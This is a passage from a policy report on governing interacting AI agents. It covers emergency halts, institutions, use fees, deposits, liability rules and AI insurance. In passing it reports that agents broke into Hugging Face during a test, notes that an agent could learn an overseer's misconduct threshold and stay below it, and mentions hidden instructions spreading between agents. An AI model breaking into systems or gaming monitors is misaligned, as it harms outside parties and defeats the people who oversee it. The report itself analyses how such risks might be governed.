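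A bill in the US Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create part of this system. The Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and could order them to act after a serious incident. An order could be as narrow as suspending one pattern of use, such as calls to the compromised tool. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

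The bill targets companies whose AI systems go wrong and is less suited to an attack through a shared tool. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, offered by companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The tool's publisher and many of the platforms would probably fall outside it. The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that an incident had occurred, and companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

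The bill also doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken order. A company could challenge an order within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to reply, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill doesn't compensate businesses that lose money during that time, or give the company immunity if those businesses sue it for obeying the order.

Who pays affects how quickly anyone would act. Suppose a two-hour halt interrupts 10,000 businesses that each lose $500 an hour, or $10 million in all. If the attack is real, the halt prevents $200 million in losses. Halting is collectively worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is more than 5%.

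Suppose one platform has to decide alone. A halt would save it only $5 million of its own money in a real attack, but it would owe the businesses the full $10 million if the alarm was false. It would do best to wait until it was at least two-thirds sure, and by then the attack might be over. A common fund or an insurer could pay for honest mistakes instead. But a platform that paid nothing might halt its competitors' business too readily, so it should still have to pay some of the cost and publish its reasons.

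| Step | Who could do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the reports | Response team at a national AI institute | A duty or agreement to report quickly |
| Verify who is reporting | Technical non-profit | A trusted issuer |
| Block the tool for two hours | Platforms, through an industry agreement | The agreement |
| Order a longer halt | Regulators in each country | Authority over all the platforms |
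| Protect those who halt in good faith | National lawmakers | A law |
| Pay for mistakes | Common fund or insurer | Contributions |

A research funder could pay for practice drills before any of this was in place. An international body could help the eight countries agree to recognise one another's orders. Without that agreement, the attacker's instructions could keep spreading through a platform in the one country that hadn't acted.

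### One lead body or several?

The halt needs several institutions, but that doesn't mean they should all be equals. Separate bodies can work against one another. Cihon and colleagues cite hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to use them because they spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to amend the treaty. Similarly, a privacy regulator might tell platforms to delete agents' messages quickly while a safety body wanted them kept for investigators.

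Taking part in many bodies is also expensive. A large developer can send staff to every meeting, but a small country or a patients' charity may have to choose one.

But relying on a single body puts all coordination at risk if that body fails. Cihon and colleagues warn that a weak central institution can be worse than none, because its existence discourages people from building a better one. They recommend watching whether separate bodies begin to organise themselves. The emergency response teams eventually did, but only after about two years and a second major incident.

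Reid and colleagues expect shared infrastructure for emergency halts and monitoring to be much cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on systems without it. This favours starting with services that are useful on their own, such as a response team or an identity issuer, rather than waiting for a treaty.

It is probably best to divide the work but make one public body in each country responsible for finding the gaps. That body would list the tasks, record who had accepted each one, and report to lawmakers every year on those nobody was doing, so that no one could later claim to have assumed someone else was handling them. A national AI institute is the most plausible choice because it has the technical skill and already answers to a government. It would not own the whole problem, since it still couldn't order a halt.

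### What could go wrong after someone takes charge

A lead body could come to serve the companies it is supposed to watch, a problem political scientists call capture. This is a particular danger with AI because developers know the most about their models and employ many of the people a regulator would want to hire. An institute that depends on developers for early access to models may also hesitate to embarrass them.

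Dividing the work among several bodies doesn't remove the danger of industry influence. Cihon and colleagues note that a central body gives lobbyists a single target, while several smaller ones favour companies rich enough to lobby them all. Public funding and a legal right to information would help, because the body wouldn't have to ask developers for money or information. Being open about its own mistakes would also help. Let's Encrypt began publishing detailed accounts of its failures before this was common. It was unsure whether people would trust it less, and found that they trusted it more.

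Another risk is that a government announces a lead body but doesn't fund it. The Quadripartite has this problem with drug resistance, and the US office that warns satellite operators about collisions could soon have it too. If a government told its AI institute to collect reports of failures between agents but gave it no extra staff, the reports would pile up unread. Companies would believe they had passed on a warning, and the institute would have a record of receiving it.

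Naming an owner could also lead everyone else to relax their own checks. Suppose 100 failures a year start between agents, and deployers catch half of them, so 50 cause harm. A new monitoring body then catches 30% of the failures that deployers miss. If deployers keep up their checks, only 35 failures cause harm. But if they cut back and catch only 20, the new body catches 24 of the remaining 80, and 56 cause harm, which is more than the 50 before the body existed.

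Nobody has measured how strongly deployers would react, so these numbers only show that the effect could cancel out the benefit. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by keeping deployers and developers liable for failures they should have caught themselves. The clinic's supplier, for example, would still be liable for an ambiguous order form, even if a public body was also looking for such forms.

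## What incentives could pay for safe interaction?

Some incentives encourage people to develop missing tools and knowledge for interacting AI agents, while others discourage companies from using agents in ways that harm outsiders. A research grant could fund a way to trace errors between companies, and a fee could keep agents from flooding a queue, but neither could replace the other. The grant, for instance, wouldn't stop shops from profiting when their pricing agents collude. So far, funders have offered grants, insurers sell some cover, and California has changed its liability law, but most other incentives are still only proposals.

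| Design | Gap it could close | What someone has to measure | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Creates tools and knowledge** | | | |
| Research grant | How groups of agents fail | Quality of the research | In use |
| Prize | A tool for tracing errors | Success on a secret test | Invented example |
| Fixed yearly payment | An identity issuer or response team | Readiness | Invented example |
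| Exclusivity or priority | Too little reward for careful agents | Which agents passed a test | Invented example |
| **Restrains harmful use** | | | |
| Use fee | Flooded queues and databases | Each company's use, and its cost to others | Paper proposal |
| Deposit | Abandoned or reckless agents | Shutdown or misconduct | Paper proposal for misconduct |
| Purchasing condition | Missing records and safeguards | Compliance | Paper proposal |
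| Liability | Careless choice of partners | Cause and fault | One excuse abolished in California |
| Insurance | Untested agents | Likely losses | On sale, with low limits |

### Paying for missing tools

Grants suit questions whose answers nobody can specify in advance, such as which mixtures of agents tend to collude. The $10 million joint call funds this kind of work, but researchers may be scarcer than money. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect that at most fifty people worldwide study failures among groups of agents full-time. An applicant could game a grant by relabelling single-agent research as multi-agent research, so a funder should ask for tests that compare cases with one principal to cases with several.

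A prize pays only for a finished tool. Suppose a government offers $5 million for software that traces errors through five companies' agents. Judges plant 200 errors in a test market, and the first team to trace 180 of them wins. The judges have to keep the errors secret, or teams will build software that recognises the test. A small team may need a grant before it can compete, and the winner has no reason to maintain the software afterwards.

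A fixed yearly payment could keep such a tool running. It suits services that must be ready even when nobody is using them, much as Britain's subscription is meant to keep antibiotics available. Paying per warning would give a response team a reason to send too many, and paying per certificate would give an identity issuer a reason to approve doubtful applicants. A fixed payment removes both incentives but lets the provider do too little. The government could check for this by running an unannounced emergency drill and timing the response.

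Market exclusivity works badly for shared tools. A drug works just as well for one patient if another can't afford it, but a clinic can use an identity system to check a supplier only if the supplier has joined too. If one company were the only lawful issuer of identities for seven years, it could charge high prices, and every business that stayed out would make the system less useful to those that had paid.

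Priority treatment is more promising. A marketplace could move agents that had recently passed a joint safety test to the front of its queue. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks can make careful agents slower and more expensive, so they may lose customers to reckless ones. Priority would offset some of this disadvantage. But a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and deploy a faster one, so the marketplace would have to check that the deployed version was the one tested. The benefit also shrinks as more agents qualify, and disappears once they all do.

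### Discouraging harmful use

A fee per request could relieve the overloaded queue in Anthropic's experiment, where agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. At one cent a request, those requests would have cost $24,000, or about $205 for each accepted job. An agent that needed ten requests to place one job would have paid ten cents. The operator would have to know whom to bill. If each agent got some free requests, a company could avoid the fee by spreading its work over thousands of agents, so any free allowance should go to the company.

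Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar charge for adding data to a shared database. Redundant entries make searches more expensive and less accurate for everyone. An agent would therefore pay a high fee for an entry that was 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. It could try to avoid the fee by rewording an old entry. The fee could also discourage useful repetition, such as a second buyer's report that a supplier delivers late.

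Another option is a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial trades. This would discourage spam, but it would also charge agents for useful questions, such as when a clinic's agent asks a supplier what "delivery date" means.

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a system in which agents pay one another in a currency made for them. If two assistants want the same holiday rental, the one whose user cares more can pay the other to give way. No regulator has to set the price. However, an assistant could pretend to want the rental to collect money for withdrawing, and users with more of the currency could outbid everyone else.

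Refundable deposits could help get abandoned agents shut down. Suppose a travel company goes out of business but its booking agent keeps reserving hotel rooms. A fine would achieve little, because the company has no money. If it had paid a $1,000 deposit when it registered the agent, its creditors would have a reason to shut the agent down and collect the money. Before returning the deposit, the registry would confirm that the agent's credentials no longer worked and that its scheduled tasks had stopped. Confirming that no copy was running under another name would be much harder. Deposits also tie up money. A company with 10,000 agents would have to set aside $10 million, which at 5% interest would cost it $500,000 a year.

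Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent put up a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. The money would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. An agent could learn the overseer's threshold for misconduct and stay just below it. For monitoring in general, Tomašev and colleagues suggest changing the thresholds and keeping them secret. That would make gaming harder, but it would also make it harder for honest companies to know what the rules require.

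Governments can attach conditions to licences and to their own purchases. No regulator licenses agents in general, but a financial regulator could require banks to record what their agents exchange with outside agents. A public health service could refuse to buy a purchasing agent that didn't keep such records or couldn't be halted in an emergency. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments consider using private safety standards in their purchasing rules.

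Such conditions work best when they require a result. Trout and colleagues compare asking whether a car has brakes with asking how quickly it stops. A buyer of agents could likewise ask how often an agent passed on hidden instructions in 1,000 staged attacks, rather than whether it had a filter. The buyer would pay a higher price for the extra safety. Companies that didn't want government customers could ignore the conditions, and a seller could supply a safe version to hospitals and a cheaper one to everyone else.

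### Who would pay the $30 million?

The ten deployers still need a way to pay for their monitoring service, which costs $30 million a year and is worth $8 million a year to each of them. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that a company benefits whether or not it pays.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Yearly result for each company | Who escapes | If one company leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
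| Voluntary membership | Perhaps only four, at $7.5 million each | Payers gain $0.5 million, the rest $8 million | Up to six companies | If only four were paying, the service closes |
| Equal compulsory levy | All ten, at $3 million each | All gain $5 million | Companies beyond the law's reach | The other nine pay $3.3 million each |
| Levy by agent activity | All ten, in proportion to use | Depends on use and benefit | Companies that hide their activity | The others pay a higher rate |
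| Government payment for delivery | Taxpayers | All gain $8 million | All ten, except as taxpayers | The service continues |

All ten companies should prefer the equal levy to having no service, though each would like an exemption for itself. A company could avoid the levy only by giving up its agents or moving them out of the government's reach. If it moved them abroad and still benefited from the service, it would gain the full $8 million, while the other nine would each gain about $4.7 million.

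The equal levy is less attractive when companies differ in size. Suppose one deployer accounts for 30% of all agent activity and another for 2%, and they benefit in proportion, by $24 million and $1.6 million. An equal levy would leave the small company $1.4 million worse off. Under a levy proportional to activity, the small company would pay $600,000 and the large one $9 million, so both would gain.

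But companies may not benefit in proportion to their activity. If each company still gained $8 million, the large one would lose $1 million after paying its $9 million share, giving it a reason to oppose the levy or leave. If it left, the others would pay about 43% more to cover the full cost. Any company could also reduce its bill by packing several requests into one message or by describing its agents as ordinary software. A levy based on activity might reduce excessive use a little, but its rate would depend on the cost of the service, not on the harm that each request caused.

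If the government paid for delivery, a deployer could not close the service by leaving. The government might pay only if the service caught at least 80% of the failures that inspectors had secretly planted. Without such a condition, the operator could collect its money by issuing thousands of trivial warnings. The operator would have to spend $30 million a year before knowing whether it would be paid. If it expected to miss the target one year in four, it would need $40 million in each successful year to break even. A later government could also cancel the payments, a risk that TraCSS, the American collision-warning service, has faced.

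The government could combine a levy with payment for delivery by collecting $3 million from each deployer and paying the operator only if the service met its target. This would spare taxpayers the cost and still give the operator a reason to perform. It would require a law, and somebody would first have to estimate the benefits. Nobody knows whether a real monitoring service would be worth $8 million to a deployer, and companies that expected to pay according to their benefit would have a reason to understate it.

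### When several companies cause one harm

Liability makes a company pay after its agent has caused harm, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. Unlike a use fee, it doesn't require a regulator to estimate the harm in advance. But a court has to decide who caused the harm, which is difficult when agents from several companies were involved.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46* still lets the defendant dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that others were at fault.

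These remaining arguments matter especially for interacting agents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), that courts may struggle with autonomous systems because developers and deployers can't foresee everything the systems do. AB 316 stops the clinic's supplier from arguing that its software acted autonomously, but the supplier could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen how the clinic's agent would read its form.

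In a post for a law journal, Srinivasan argues that AB 316 and similar laws assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. But an agent may now choose other companies' agents while it works, so no person selects or approves the combination. American product law has rules for manufacturers that assemble other companies' parts, but those rules assume that the manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Srinivasan adds that AB 316 doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The law's wording seems to cover every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, so the bigger gap is that it doesn't specify how much each should pay.

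Suppose a hospital asks company A's agent to arrange a vaccine delivery. The agent hires company B's agent to translate the storage instructions and company C's agent to book a lorry. The vaccines arrive too warm to use, and the hospital loses $100,000. A court finds A 20% at fault, B 30% and C 50%, but C is bankrupt. Srinivasan names three rules that lawmakers could use to extend AB 316 to such cases.

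| Rule | Who pays | What the hospital recovers | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | A or B can owe the full sum, including C's share | $100,000 | Take risks and rely on a richer partner to pay |
| Shares by fault | A pays $20,000 and B pays $30,000 | $50,000 | Give the risky work to a company with no money |
| Presumption against the developer of the directing agent | A, unless it can show that others were responsible | Up to $100,000 | Ask the customer to approve each agent, so that A seems not to have chosen them |

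Joint and several liability protects the hospital best and gives A and B a reason to check that their partners can pay. It could also lead large companies to refuse to deal with small ones. Dividing the loss by fault is fairer to A, but the hospital, which did nothing wrong, bears the cost of C's bankruptcy.

The presumption would give A a reason to keep good records, because A would need them to shift the blame. A can also find out more easily than the hospital what A's agent asked the others to do. But the presumption only works when one agent directs the rest. In the refrigerator purchase, the clinic's agent and the supplier's agent dealt with each other as buyer and seller, so it wouldn't apply to either.

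All three rules work better with good evidence. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record whenever work passes between agents, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. The agents would also need reliable identities, or the records could name the wrong company. Even then, the evidence might be incomplete. Trout and colleagues note that an agent may have followed instructions on a web page that has since changed or disappeared.

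Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a corporation, which can owe compensation as a single legal entity. The hospital would then not have to prove which agent made the mistake. But agents that work together on a single delivery usually have no shared assets to pay from, as a corporation does, so their owners would first have to contribute a deposit or buy insurance.

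Trout and colleagues discuss making the rest of the industry pay the remaining damages when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company responsible. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others. A careful developer could reasonably object to paying for a rival it had no power to stop, so such a rule should probably also give developers a right to inspect each other.

Liability would do less about collusion, because a shopper who pays 50 cents too much is unlikely to notice, let alone sue.

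### What insurers could require

An insurer can turn a company's distant risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. It can charge less for a well-tested agent and refuse to cover a reckless one. American property insurers did something similar with electricity. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards. Its mark later became a common condition for insurance.

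Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, who supervises it and whether it works with other agents. Insurers could also require regular tests, including one that corrupts an agent's messages to see whether other agents spread the error.

Another safeguard they describe is the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. The clinic's purchasing agent reads messages from unknown sellers and sends them orders, so under this rule it shouldn't see patients' records. The rule would help protect the records from an attacker, but it wouldn't prevent a misunderstanding about a delivery date.

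Some insurers already link coverage to testing. According to Fortune (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a safety standard, independent audits and insurance priced according to the agent's safety. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in insurers playing a larger role.

Munich Re has sold insurance since 2018 that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. In February 2026, it joined the insurer Mosaic to offer AI developers and vendors up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Trout and colleagues found separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, but they expect the largest deployments to need ten to a hundred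 times as much.

A policy that pays when a model performs badly might not have helped the clinic, because none of the three agents malfunctioned. Trout and colleagues consider it an open question how to word cover for failures that emerge between agents. Even for simpler failures, the developer may blame the customer for setting up the agent badly while the customer blames the developer, leaving their insurers to argue over who pays, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would also raise the question of whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under cyber policies, and insurers are unsure, as BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports.

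Companies are losing AI cover they may think they have. In March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in ordinary policies that didn't mention AI. But since January, standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies and that most customers haven't checked theirs. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, says most companies haven't bought a separate AI policy either.

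Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because failures among agents could produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If one flaw could hit all 1,000 companies together, it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same in both cases, but paying $1 billion at once could bankrupt the insurer. Three developers supply the models for more than 80% of business use, so Trout and colleagues consider it reasonable for insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a developer's model. That exclusion would leave deployers without cover for some of the failures they have least control over.

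Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, is one of the new companies trying to fill the gap. It has raised $10 million to monitor a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (Insurance Business, 2026). Its monitoring could stop an agent from making an obviously improper payment. But monitoring on the clinic's side wouldn't show how the supplier's system had interpreted the order unless the supplier shared its records.

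Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some insurers have helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They conclude that governments will have to require companies to disclose severe incidents.

Insurers could also pay for the ten deployers' monitoring service. Suppose the service is worth $8 million to each deployer entirely because it prevents losses that an insurer would otherwise cover. An insurer covering three of the deployers would save $24 million, which is less than the service costs. An insurer covering four would save $32 million and could profitably buy the service alone, although rival insurers would then benefit for free. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share such costs through an industry body, as American car insurers do to fund crash tests.

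They also propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for developers of the most advanced models. American nuclear operators have one, and it helps them police one another's safety. If the ten deployers formed a mutual, it would cover all their insured losses, so it would have a reason to buy the monitoring service. A deployer that left to avoid its share of the $30 million would also lose its insurance.
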